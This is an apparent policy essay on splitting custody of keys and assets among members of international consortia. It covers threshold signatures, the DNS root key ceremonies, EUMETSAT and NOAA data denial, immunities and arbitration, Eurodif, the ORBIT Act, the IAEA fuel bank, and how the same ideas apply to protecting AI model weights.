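With a threshold signature, nobody rebuilds the key. Each holder uses its share to compute a partial signature, and anyone can combine *k* of these into a complete signature. This works because the secret is a weighted sum of the shares, with weights that depend only on which holders take part. For A and B, the secret is twice A's share minus B's, or 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

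Suppose signing a message meant multiplying it by the key, 7. For the message 4, the correct signature would be 4 × 7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. A computes 4 × 10 = 40, or 7 modulo 11, and B computes 4 × 2 = 8. Twice A's result minus B's is 14 − 8 = 6, the correct signature, and neither has shown the other their share.

This toy version is useless because anyone could divide the signature by the message to find the key. BLS, a widely used scheme named after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, keeps the same structure but multiplies points on an elliptic curve, an operation designed to be impractical to reverse.

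The finished signature looks like one from a single signer, so a satellite or server can check it the same way whether or not the key is divided. It also doesn't show which members signed, so a consortium that wants to hold them to account has to keep the partial signatures.

Threshold signatures do not prevent members from signing what they do not understand. An operator that prepares a long list of satellite commands for them to sign has much the same advantage over such members as it has over a board that votes on the operator's budgets.

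### How many holders should it take?

When any *k* of *n* holders can use a key together, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block its use, so *k* also sets how large a minority must be to have a veto. Shamir recognised that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group whose members distrust one another.

If more than *n* − *k* shares are lost, no one can recover the key. The table shows the choices for nine holders. Its last two columns assume that each share has a 10 percent chance of being lost and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being stolen.

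| Holders needed to act (*k*) | Holders needed to block | Shares the group can lose | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | under 0.001% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 5.3% | under 0.001% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 61% | under 0.001% |

Requiring five of nine shares to recover the key balances the risk of loss against the risk of theft. It follows Shamir's rule of setting *n* = 2*k* − 1, where *n* is the number of shares and *k* is the number needed to recover the key. A 2022 summary of *How to share a secret* explains that the group can then recover the key after losing almost half the shares, while a thief who steals almost half learns nothing about it. The rule suits a group that considers losing the key as bad as having it stolen. Requiring six or seven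 of nine would be better for a consortium if a lost key would only interrupt a service but a stolen one would give an enemy control of the system.

Lost shares also let fewer holders block use of the key. Under a six-of-nine threshold, blocking takes four holders. If two shares are lost, any two of the remaining seven holders can block. The members should therefore replace lost shares quickly. They can keep the same key by issuing new shares from a new random polynomial with the same constant term and destroying the old shares. A thief who has stolen one or two old shares then has to start again.

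The percentages assume that shares are lost or stolen independently, which is optimistic if several holders live in the same country. One court order or police raid could reach all of them. What matters is how many shares a single government can reach. If that number is *h*, the condition for denying the government both command and veto is the same as for weighted votes:

*h* < *k* ≤ *n* − *h*.

Suppose a key is split into nine shares, any *k* of which are enough to use it. If one government can control three shares, setting *k* to 4, 5 or 6 prevents it from either using the key alone or blocking the other members from using it. If it can control five, no value of *k* prevents both.

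A consortium can also set different thresholds for different keys, much as EUMETSAT requires different majorities for different decisions. Operators must move a satellite within hours if it is about to collide with debris, so a low threshold makes sense for routine manoeuvres. Transferring a satellite to a new operator is less urgent, so that key can require seven signatures.

### The internet's root key

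The best public record of split custody comes from the Domain Name System, which turns internet names into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists who runs each ending, such as .com or .fr. Digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads up to a single root key. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, manages this key through a function called IANA.

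ICANN's arrangement shows how split custody works over many years. It does not show how split custody works among governments with competing interests, because ICANN is not a consortium of states and the people who help guard the key do not represent governments.

IANA usually uses the root key at four ceremonies a year. At each one, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, it signs the working keys for the next three months. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, creates the working keys and, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), sends them to IANA a month or two before each ceremony. After IANA signs them, Verisign uses them to sign the root zone.

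ICANN has two sites for this and has recruited 21 outsiders, whom it calls trusted community representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by role:

| Role | People | Needed | What each person holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer, eastern site | 7 | 3 | The key to a deposit box at the site |
| Crypto officer, western site | 7 | 3 | The key to a deposit box at the site |
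| Recovery key share holder | 7 | 5, in the original design | A share of the key that unlocks the backups |

The sites normally take turns hosting the ceremonies. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, the organisation invites more than three officers each time in case someone's flight is late, and a typical ceremony takes three to four hours.

Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* describes the procedure. Two staff members open two safes. One safe contains the deposit boxes, and each box needs both an officer's key and one held by ICANN staff. The officers take out three of seven smart cards, which together activate the device that stores the root key. The device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if anyone tampers with it, as one of the representatives explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Auditors attend, and ICANN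 broadcasts the event.

The officers carry metal keys to boxes, not pieces of the root key. The boxes, the smart cards and the device stay in two ICANN buildings, one in El Segundo, California, where IANA held *Root KSK Ceremony 56* in February 2025, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia. The representatives have come from countries including Brazil, Canada and Nepal, and NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reports eight new ones from four continents. But both buildings are in the United States, so they fall under a single country's jurisdiction.

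The ceremony protects well against a dishonest employee, who would have to deceive or recruit several strangers on camera, but much less well against the host state. An American court could order ICANN's staff to open both buildings, and a locksmith could drill the deposit boxes with no foreign officer present. The pandemic showed how much the system depends on trust in the staff. ICANN had to hold ceremonies with remote-only attendance, and in April 2020 officers who could not travel sent their box keys to the staff and watched by video.

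The officers also have little power to block. Five of the seven officers at a site would have to stay away to stop a ceremony there, and ten of the fourteen to stop ceremonies at both sites. Even then, signatures already made would keep the system running for the rest of the quarter. The officers do not approve what is in the root zone either. If ICANN and Verisign removed a country's entry, Verisign could sign the new zone with its working key without any officer's agreement.

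A government that seized the root key would gain limited control, because operators elsewhere could configure their computers to stop trusting it. Doing so would be disruptive, but the possibility probably makes a seizure less attractive. No government is known to have attempted one, so the arrangement has not been tested against the government of its host country.

Replacing the key is slow. ICANN generated a new one in 2024, after it moved to new storage devices, and added it to the root zone on January 11, 2025. Computers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. ICANN reported that by July 2026, more than 95 percent of the systems that send it data had accepted the new key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, also describes a smooth process. ICANN scheduled the new key to take over all signing on October 11, 2026. Under a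 timetable presented at DNS-OARC, an association of network operators, the old key will be canceled on January 11, 2027.

This is only the second change since 2010. The first took place in October 2018. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes that ICANN had planned to replace the key about every five years. ICANN could move faster in an emergency, but any computer that did not yet have the new key would reject genuine answers. A consortium with equipment spread among many users would face the same problem if a key were stolen, so it should practise replacing its keys before an emergency.

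### EUMETSAT's encryption

EUMETSAT encrypts data mainly so that it can charge for it. Its *Council Resolutions* (2020) lists a resolution on the technical protection of data that the Council passed in November 1990. Under the policy it last amended in November 2025 (EUMETSAT, 2025), much of its data is free to everyone. The main exception is Meteosat satellite imagery less than an hour old, apart from the hourly pictures. Companies pay €4,000 a year to use this imagery themselves, and broadcasters and firms that sell forecasts pay €8,000. The national weather service of a richer country outside EUMETSAT generally pays €100,000.

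EUMETSAT supplies approved users with units that decrypt the signal, so it can cut off one user without affecting the rest. The member states set the policy in the Council, but EUMETSAT's staff control the keys. Neither the policy nor the technical guides describe splitting the keys into shares or require a member state to approve the use of the keys.

Encryption can also disrupt the service. In January 2013, a relay satellite serving American users carried data from Meteosat-10 unencrypted after persistent faults in the data's encryption.

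### The American right to withhold data

EUMETSAT owns the polar-orbiting Metop satellites, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) supplied four of the eleven instruments on the first generation, including the main imager. In return, NOAA's own satellites carried a European instrument, and the two organisations divided the orbits between them.

NOAA was merging its weather satellites with those of the US Defense Department at the time, and the military wanted to be able to keep an enemy from using the data. The Americans first proposed to decide on their own when to cut off access, according to the Space.com article *Europe Moves Ahead With Weather Satellite Blacklist*. That was technically awkward because EUMETSAT would be flying the satellites. The two sides agreed that the United States would request a cutoff and EUMETSAT would carry it out. European officials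 disliked having to draw up lists of users for this purpose, but one told the reporter that they would not resist.

NOAA and EUMETSAT signed the Data Denial Implementation Plan in February 2006. EUMETSAT's *EPS Data Denial Guide* (2009) explains how it would work:

1. In a crisis or war, NOAA tells EUMETSAT which American data to withhold, and from which users or regions.
2. EUMETSAT encrypts the signal that the satellite broadcasts directly to ground stations, and restricts access to the copies it distributes by other routes.
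3. It gives new decryption keys only to users who are still allowed to receive the data.
4. When the period ends, it changes the keys again and restores normal access. A period should not exceed 120 days unless the parties explicitly extend it.

The plan covers only data less than three hours old and exempts European instruments. It also lists public users, such as weather services and defence authorities, that keep access throughout. In 2006 the protected users were in the United States and in 30 member and cooperating states of EUMETSAT. Companies and other users in those countries had no such guarantee. Even users whom NOAA had not named could lose the data for several hours, and the guide allows up to 36 hours for their new keys to arrive.

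EUMETSAT's director of operations, Mikail Rattenborg, said the United States was delegating control of its instruments, but Lars Prahm, EUMETSAT's director-general, told SpaceNews that NOAA had a unilateral right to order a cut-off for anyone outside the protected group. Prahm's description seems closer to the documents, which leave the decision to the United States and state no ground on which EUMETSAT could refuse.

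The plan therefore gives NOAA a right to deny access to the American data, which EUMETSAT carries out as operator, rather than splitting custody of the keys. It somewhat resembles a two-of-two threshold, since NOAA cannot encrypt the signal by itself and EUMETSAT has agreed not to control access to the American data unless NOAA asks. In a real two-of-two arrangement, though, either side could refuse. EUMETSAT could physically refuse because its staff have the keys, but that would break an agreement with a partner whose instruments and satellites it needed.

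The dependence was mutual. In November 2005 the NOAA official Gregory Withee told EUMETSAT's Council that delays to the next American satellites had left NOAA more dependent than ever on Europe for the mid-morning orbit, as SpaceNews reported. NOAA's dependence probably helped the Europeans win the list of protected users. EUMETSAT also carries out the cut-off itself, so in practice NOAA could not quietly extend it to those users.

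NOAA is not known to have ever used the power, and Withee said in 2006 that he hoped it never would. A cut-off would be hard to hide, since the guide tells EUMETSAT's users to expect an announcement and new keys, so the rules on protected users are untested. An ordinary cut-off would not be capture, because EUMETSAT agreed to it in advance.

The power is now close to expiring because it applies only to the three first-generation satellites. eoPortal's *MetOp (Meteorological Operational Satellite Program of Europe)* (2023) records that the oldest retired in 2021. The other two date from 2012 and 2018. American instruments on the 2012 satellite were still supplying data in May 2026, when NOAA (2026) reported that service had resumed after a 42-minute interruption.

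The second generation carries no American weather instruments. *Metop SGA1 begins delivering atmospheric data weeks after launch* (Marchand, 2025) reports that the first of these satellites launched on August 13, 2025. NOAA and EUMETSAT's *Agreement on a Joint Polar System* (2015), which covers the new satellites, has no clause on data denial and lets EUMETSAT set the policy on other users' access to data from its instruments. Europe may have had other reasons for building its own instruments, such as supporting its industry, but replacing the American ones removed a power that the 2006 negotiations had only limited.

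## Immunities, headquarters agreements and arbitration

Split custody protects a key better against theft than against court orders, because a court can order every holder within its reach to hand over a share. Only a legal bar can prevent this. Immunity keeps a state's courts and officials from suing, searching, taxing or seizing an organization or its property, and a headquarters agreement sets out the organization's rights in its host state. Disputes still have to be settled, so these treaties usually provide for arbitration, which is binding settlement by a tribunal outside any member's courts.

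Intelsat had no legal personality, and so no property of its own to protect, until its permanent agreement took effect in 1973. The agreement exempted Intelsat from income tax, and from customs duties on its satellites and their parts. It left immunity from lawsuits to later treaties: a headquarters agreement with the United States and a protocol among the other members. Each treaty was to set the terms of its own termination, so the United States might have been able to end the headquarters agreement and remain a member.

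### What EUMETSAT's immunity covers

EUMETSAT's rules are easier to examine because they explicitly address nearly every action a hostile state might take. They come from its *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2017), which binds the member states that have joined it, and its *Headquarters Agreement* (2017) with Germany.

| What a state might do | Protection | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sue EUMETSAT | Immunity for its official activities | Commercial activity, road accidents, counterclaims |
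| Tax it | No direct taxes; refunds of sales tax | Charges for public utilities |
| Search its offices | German officials need the director-general's consent | Fires and other disasters; delivery of court papers |
| Read its files | Archives are inviolable, including data recordings and computer programs | None listed |
| Seize its property | No requisition, confiscation or expropriation | Courts can order temporary restraints in cases where they can hear a lawsuit |
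| Arrest its staff | The director-general cannot be arrested unless caught in the act | Other staff have immunity only for official acts |
| Refuse export licences | Goods that EUMETSAT needs for official work are exempt from export bans | Binds only the states that have joined the protocol |

The legal protections for individuals have gaps. Under the headquarters agreement, German citizens and permanent residents don't get the director-general's immunity from arrest or the staff's exemption from military service. A German director-general could therefore be arrested in Darmstadt, though not sued over official acts. The staff rules cover individual experts and people with permanent appointments, so an outside contractor's employees are probably not protected.

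The inviolable premises are the parts of a building in Darmstadt that are marked on a plan. A data centre or ground station elsewhere would need its own agreement or have to rely on the general protection of property and archives.

EUMETSAT's export rule would have helped Intelsat, whose agreement dealt with customs duties but not export licences. But the rule covers only goods that EUMETSAT itself exports or imports. An American company that wants to sell a component to a European satellite builder still needs an American licence, because the United States is not a member of EUMETSAT.

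The protocol's largest gap is a sentence on security, which says that nothing in the protocol affects a state's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary in the interests of its security". A government that wanted to search the control centre would presumably rely on this sentence. EUMETSAT could argue that the search was not necessary, and a tribunal could decide the point because the text does not make the state the sole judge of necessity, but the ruling would come after the search was finished.

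Newer agreements close some smaller gaps. The UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) makes the institute's property immune from any "freeze", whoever holds the property and whether ministers, courts or Parliament order the freeze. EUMETSAT's protocol doesn't mention freezing or who holds the property. A body that keeps its money in a bank and its data with a hosting company would want both additions.

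### Exceptions and waiver

Immunity has exceptions because few suppliers would sign a contract they could never enforce. EUMETSAT must therefore put an arbitration clause in its written contracts, except those with staff, and it has no immunity against the enforcement of an award. Its Council can also waive immunity in a particular case, and must do so where immunity would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm EUMETSAT. The Convention sets no special majority for a waiver, so more than half of the states voting should be enough, but the host state cannot waive EUMETSAT's immunity by itself.

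Courts have tested immunity mostly in ordinary disputes. Two contract workers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt asked German courts to recognise them as agency employees. The courts held that the agency was immune, and in 1999 the European Court of Human Rights agreed, in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, largely because the workers had other ways to pursue their claims. The case is good evidence that a host's courts will respect immunity when the host has little at stake.

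A US law of 1945 gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete at the time, but foreign governments have since lost it for commercial activity. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that organisations relying on the 1945 law had lost it too. The law also lets the President withdraw an organisation's immunities. A consortium in the United States would therefore be safer with its immunities written into its own treaty, although a later act of Congress can override the treaty in American courts.

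### How arbitration works

Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, any member state could start arbitration against another, or against Intelsat, if they had not settled a legal dispute within a reasonable time. Intelsat could do the same against a member. The procedure assumed that the other side might not cooperate:

1. The complaining side sent a statement of the dispute, the remedy it wanted and the name of its arbitrator.
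2. The other side had 60 days to name an arbitrator. If it did not, the chairman of a standing panel chose one from a list of experts whom governments had nominated.
3. The two arbitrators had 30 days to agree on a president from the panel. If they failed, either could ask the chairman, who had ten days to appoint one.
4. The tribunal ruled on any objection to its authority, then considered written arguments in private. If one side stayed away, the tribunal could decide for the other, but only after checking that the claim was sound in fact and law.
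5. Two of the three arbitrators could decide the case, and their decision was binding.

A state that refused to take part could delay the tribunal by little more than three months. It couldn't easily pack the tribunal either, because the Assembly, where each state had one vote, chose the panel's eleven members, and they elected the chairman by secret ballot.

EUMETSAT disputes go to an arbitration panel formed for each case. Each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators then have two months to choose a chairman, who may not come from a country in the dispute. If anyone misses a deadline, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Neither side can appeal the award.

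The only power Intelsat's tribunals had that mattered for capture was to declare a governing body's decision void because it broke the treaty. Such a ruling bound every member, so a minority outvoted on the Board could have asked outsiders to strike down an unlawful decision. While a case was pending, however, a tribunal could only "indicate" interim measures, which offered weak protection against a host already inside the control centre.

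A state could also escape arbitration by leaving. Withdrawal from Intelsat took three months, and any dispute that arose afterwards could go to arbitration only if the former member consented. A host could have given notice, waited, and then seized the facilities without facing a tribunal under the treaty. EUMETSAT's Convention is much better on this point because a state that leaves remains bound by each programme until that programme ends, which for weather satellites can take decades. The German headquarters agreement lasts as long as the Convention and protocol are in force in Germany.

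No member is known to have used either procedure against a host that tried to take control.

### Enforcing an award against a state

A party that wins an arbitration award against a state may be unable to collect it. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in about 170 countries must recognise foreign arbitral awards, with limited exceptions. But a state that loses may still be immune from execution, meaning the seizure of its property. The winner generally has to find property that the state uses for business, because embassies, warships and most central bank reserves are protected.

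A state that agrees to arbitrate may give up some of this protection. The French litigation over Eurodif, reported in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1980), raised that question early. In 2000, in a case against Qatar, France's highest civil court held that a state which accepts arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce waives its immunity from execution. A 2016 French law made it harder to seize a state's property.

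The other members have quicker remedies inside the consortium. A EUMETSAT member loses its vote if it owes more than a year's contributions, unless two thirds of the others excuse it. A member also cannot vote on its own expulsion.

Expelling a large member is risky, however. If the expelled state paid a share *c* of the budget, everybody else's contribution rises by

*c* / (1 − *c*).

If a member's departure would raise the other members' contributions by more than one fifth, which happens when its own share is above one sixth, EUMETSAT is to be dissolved unless the Council decides otherwise. Germany, the host, pays around a fifth. Expelling it could therefore dissolve the whole organisation, which gives the members a good reason to prefer moving the headquarters.

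### Eurodif and the Iranian loan

Eurodif had none of these protections. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, only French law governed its operation, whereas Urenco is based on a treaty among its host governments.

*Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, sets out the contracts. France and Iran agreed in 1974 to cooperate on nuclear power. In February 1975 Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran also took 40 percent of a new company, Sofidif, and the French commission held the rest. Sofidif owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly owned 10 percent of Eurodif, and it was entitled to 10 percent of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future enrichment, according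 to Arms Control Today.

Iran's revolutionary government broke these agreements first. In early 1979 it stopped paying what it owed and telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed. In June it announced it was giving up nuclear power and would take no enriched uranium. The plant began operating that year, and Iran never received any fuel from it.

Eurodif and Sofidif started arbitration under the contracts. To secure payment, they also asked a Paris court to freeze the repayments that France owed Iran on the loan. The court froze a provisional nine billion francs, then worth about $2 billion, twice the original loan.

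Iran argued that its money was immune as the property of a foreign state. The case took most of a decade:

- In 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal agreed with Iran and lifted the freeze. It reasoned that the money, once repaid, would be ordinary public funds.
- In 1984 the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling. A state could lose its immunity if the money had been set aside for the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim.
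- In 1986 the Court of Appeal of Versailles found that the loan met this test, and restored the freeze.
- In 1989 the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's last appeals. It added that a court could freeze assets without interfering in the arbitration, since it did not have to decide who was right.

The freeze was convenient for France. The French commission owed Iran the money and also controlled Sofidif, one of the two companies that had asked for the freeze. The French court order let a French state body keep Iran's money while its own subsidiary pursued a claim against Iran. The 1982 ruling shows that the judges weren't simply doing the government's bidding, and the principle they settled on was reasonable. But Iran had to argue its case for ten years in its opponent's courts.

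Other French companies wanted the same money. After an arbitral award in July 1985, the reactor builder Framatome applied to freeze the repayments, according to the report of *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*. A creditor of a foreign state can find few assets more easily than a debt that its own government owes to that state.

### What Iran recovered

France and Iran began to settle while court proceedings were still under way. Under a late 1986 agreement, France repaid $330 million and the two governments referred the loan dispute to international arbitration. Iran's parliament ratified the agreement in May 1987, according to *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987) in the oil newsletter MEES. Groups allied with Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon at the time, and many observers linked the repayment to efforts to free them,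 so it is hard to say how much of the money was recovered through legal action.

By July 1991 uranium was the only remaining obstacle in the talks between France and Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French newspaper reports that Iran's foreign minister had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. France refused. Iran had no working nuclear power station, and France had just announced that it would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

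In a separate case, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other French companies 4.06 billion francs ($716 million) for cancelling a nuclear power station (MEES, *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute*, October 1991). The governments reached a full settlement at the end of 1991. Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion, including interest, and the French companies received compensation, partly through an export insurer.

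American prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1975 level, so $1.6 billion bought roughly two thirds of what the loan could have bought when Iran made it. Even so, getting back the principal with some interest was a fairly good result for Iran after a revolution and a broken contract.

Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif only attended Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends. From February 2007, France blocked the dividends too, under a UN Security Council resolution that froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

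Iran therefore recovered money through legal action and diplomacy, but not access to fuel. This is weaker evidence of the law's limits than it first appears, because Iran had cancelled its own orders and no tribunal is known to have ruled on whether France had to deliver. Even if one had ruled for Iran, France could have refused an export licence and paid damages. Tribunals are good at setting damages for a breach, but damages are a poor substitute for fuel or any other service that a member joined a consortium to get and cannot buy elsewhere.

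Immunity for Eurodif would not have helped Iran either, because the host led the majority inside the consortium. Immunity protects a shared body from outsiders, including the host's courts, but does not protect a small member from the body's own majority.

### The ORBIT Act

Intelsat had immunity, but the United States found a way around it. The U.S. Congress passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (ORBIT Act), which became law on March 17, 2000, to turn Intelsat and Inmarsat, a similar organisation for ships and other mobile users, into fully private companies.

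The United States could not order this by voting. Its signatory, Comsat, held only about a fifth of Intelsat's shares by then, well under the vote cap, and the American government had one vote out of 143 in the Assembly. The act used American powers outside the treaty instead:

- If Intelsat had not privatised in a way that protected competition by April 1, 2001, the Federal Communications Commission had to limit or refuse the use of its satellites by American customers. This applied to "non-core" services, which meant nearly everything except ordinary telephone calls and occasional television broadcasts.
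- Until privatisation, Intelsat could offer no additional services, and the United States was to oppose its applications for new orbital positions.
- The commission could cut what American telephone companies paid to carriers in certain member countries. The list could include countries outside the World Trade Organization that did not support privatisation.
- None of the limits on non-core services could interfere with those that American security agencies needed.

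Intelsat's immunity did not protect it, because the commission could bar American companies from being its customers without suing it or interfering with its property. The treaty gave Intelsat no right to sell in any member's market.

The act also ended Comsat's immunity as a signatory for its future actions, regardless of any other law or executive agreement. In 1991 a federal appeals court had upheld that immunity when PanAmSat, a private competitor, sued Comsat over its role in Intelsat.

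### Pressure or competition?

It is hard to give the act all the credit for privatisation. Clinton (2000) noted in *Statement on Signing the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications* that Intelsat's members had agreed in October 1999, five months before the act became law, to privatise fully by early 2001. Inmarsat had already privatised in 1999. Clinton also said he would treat several provisions as advisory, including the one on opposing new orbital positions, because they interfered with the President's power over foreign affairs.

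The members had good commercial reasons to want a change. Undersea optical cables had taken much of the telephone traffic between continents since the late 1980s, and private satellites competed for television. Many members were privatising their own telephone companies, which had little reason to stay in a treaty organisation that took years to make a decision. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, linked INTELSAT's privatisation to the growth of competition in the 1990s in the introduction to its 2005 testimony. In an earlier report, the GAO found that people in the industry credited trade agreements and a general trend towards privatisation, more than the ORBIT Act, for better access to foreign markets. That finding concerns the act's effects abroad and does not show why Intelsat's members voted as they did.

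But Congress had threatened penalties before the law was enacted. The House of Representatives passed a bill with similar penalties in May 1998, and the Senate passed its first version of the ORBIT Act in July 1999, three months before the members' decision. Clinton credited six years of American effort as well as changing commercial conditions.

The terms of Intelsat's privatisation are a better guide to American influence than the decision to privatise. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies. The United States wanted the public to own most of New Skies, but the plan mostly followed the other members' wishes, according to Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004). For Intelsat as a whole, the United States had the final say, according to the same article. The ORBIT Act required the successor to be an ordinary company under national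 law, with no immunities and a board that its former owners did not control.

On July 18, 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda and lost its tax exemption and other privileges, according to *Tax Policy*, a 2004 GAO report. The transfer came more than three months after the act's deadline, but the United States did not bar Intelsat from its market. The act had also required a public share offering by the end of 2002 at the latest. Congress relaxed that requirement in 2004, and private equity firms bought Intelsat in January 2005 before it had sold any shares to the public.

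Competition probably made some form of privatisation likely, and American pressure mainly affected its timing and terms. The members agreed to the change under their own rules and the United States did not end up running the company, so this was not capture. However, the vote cap, immunity and arbitration clause together did not protect the consortium from a member whose market it could not do without. No member is known to have taken the United States to arbitration over the act.

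### What ITSO can enforce

The treaty organisation continued after 2001 as the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which has 149 member states. Its task is to hold the private company, Intelsat, to its promises to maintain global coverage, serve countries that depend on it for their connections, and give all customers access without discrimination. Since July 2025 these obligations have also applied to SES, the Luxembourg company that bought Intelsat.

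ITSO's main instrument is a contract, the Public Services Agreement. The same man, Conny Kullman, signed it for both sides, as the outgoing head of the treaty organisation and the first chief executive of the company. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) describes how little it can do with it:

- The company pays ITSO's budget, and members pay nothing. According to the director-general, Intelsat refused to use the contract's formula and set a lower figure of its own.
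- The contract contains no penalties, and ITSO can change it only with the company's consent.
- Intelsat stopped giving ITSO some of the information it had earlier agreed to supply.
- ITSO can start arbitration, but it needs money to do so. A fund for disputes began at $500,000, and the contract allowed only one top-up.

ITSO started arbitration in late 2019. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in the United States in May 2020, which stopped the case before a final ruling. During the bankruptcy, some member states had to lend ITSO money to keep it going. This is ITSO's account, and Intelsat might describe the dispute differently. It is one of the few cases in which a treaty body used its arbitration clause against an operator, and the clause failed because the bankruptcy case in a national court took priority. ITSO now worries that a future bankruptcy court could let Intelsat drop the agreement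 entirely.

ITSO has more leverage over Intelsat through the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the company inherited, which the members regard as their common heritage. The United States and Britain hold the international registrations for them. Under a treaty amendment in force since 2017, if Intelsat gives up these frequencies, misuses them or goes bankrupt, the two governments may authorise their use only by companies that have signed a public services agreement. Intelsat's bankruptcy triggered this rule, but the company had already signed such an agreement, so the rule gave no reason to take the frequencies away.

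The amendment also depends on the two governments to enforce it. ITSO wants the United States to confirm the conditions in the company's American licences whenever the company changes owner. After 2001, the other members' best protection against the company was therefore the US regulator that Congress had used to push Intelsat into privatisation.

### The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Eurodif's partners depended on a host that ran the plant and owned much of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, owns the uranium it keeps in reserve for countries that fear losing their supply of nuclear fuel. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full load of a large power reactor, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The agency and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in 2015, and French and Kazakh suppliers delivered the uranium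 in late 2019. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for the project, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

A country can buy from the bank if it has lost its supply for political or other non-commercial reasons and cannot replace it on the market. The country must accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material, and the agency's board must have no open questions about the country's compliance. It pays the market price in advance. The agency's director-general applies these criteria, so neither Kazakhstan nor the original supplier has a say in who qualifies.

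The International Atomic Energy Agency's low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan avoids the conflict of interest in Eurodif, where the host, France, was a creditor, a debtor and the largest shareholder. Kazakhstan has no claim to the uranium, and the agency's property is immune from seizure. But the bank would not have solved Iran's problem in 1991, because Iran had no working power reactor to refuel.

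The host still has physical control. Kazakh staff guard and handle the uranium, and the agency would have no force of its own to recover it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so deliveries also have to cross other countries. The agency has transit agreements with Russia and China, but either country could delay a shipment to a customer it disliked.

No country is known to have bought fuel from the bank, and Kazakhstan is not known to have tried to withhold any, so the bank is untested. Kazakhstan also has little motive to interfere. It is the world's largest uranium producer and hosts the bank partly to show that it is a reliable supplier. Seizing the fuel would give it one reactor load and could drive away customers from its much larger uranium business.

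## Dividing control of AI model weights and data centres

If Kazakhstan seized the IAEA's uranium, the agency would know how many tonnes it had lost, and Kazakhstan would need a reactor or a buyer to benefit from it. Copying an AI model's weights, by contrast, leaves nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk and can be sent abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

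Many of the protections for satellites and centrifuges work because a thief still lacks something needed to use what was taken. Satellite owners can change the command keys, and a host that seized a Urenco plant would eventually run out of centrifuges. Even with Khan's drawings, Pakistan took years to build a working plant. But a member that copies AI model weights needs only enough chips to run them, and can use them without the other members from the first day. The others can expel or sue it, but they can't get the copy back.

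A member that steals a copy of the model's weights gets only one version, which becomes outdated. The remaining members still have the staff, data and computing power to train a better one. Their advantage is smaller if the stolen model is good enough to help the member that took it build the next one.

### Storage, training and use

| Stage | Where the weights are | Who could copy them | Main protection |
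|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | In encrypted files and backups | Anyone who gathers enough shares of the key | Split custody |
| Training | In the memory of thousands of chips, for months | The host, the operator's engineers | Confidential computing, or dividing the layers |
| Use | In every data centre that runs the model | The host of each one, and its operator | The same |

Storage is the easiest stage to protect. The members encrypt the weights and split the key, so any *k* of *n* holders can decrypt the file together. Every member can then keep an encrypted copy in its own country. If the host seizes the data centre, *k* of the others can still recover the model.

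Splitting the private key among the members need not slow down training. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a file using the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The training program can therefore save a new encrypted copy of the weights every hour without involving the members.

Splitting the encryption key does not protect the weights during training and use, because chips can't ordinarily compute with encrypted weights. To produce an answer, they multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, which requires the unencrypted values. A readable copy therefore sits in working memory, in a data centre on some state's territory.

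However well the weights are protected, a member that can query the model without limit already has much of the benefit of owning it, and can train an imitation on its answers. The members would need to agree on usage quotas and keep records of use, and someone other than the host should enforce the quotas.

### Confidential computing

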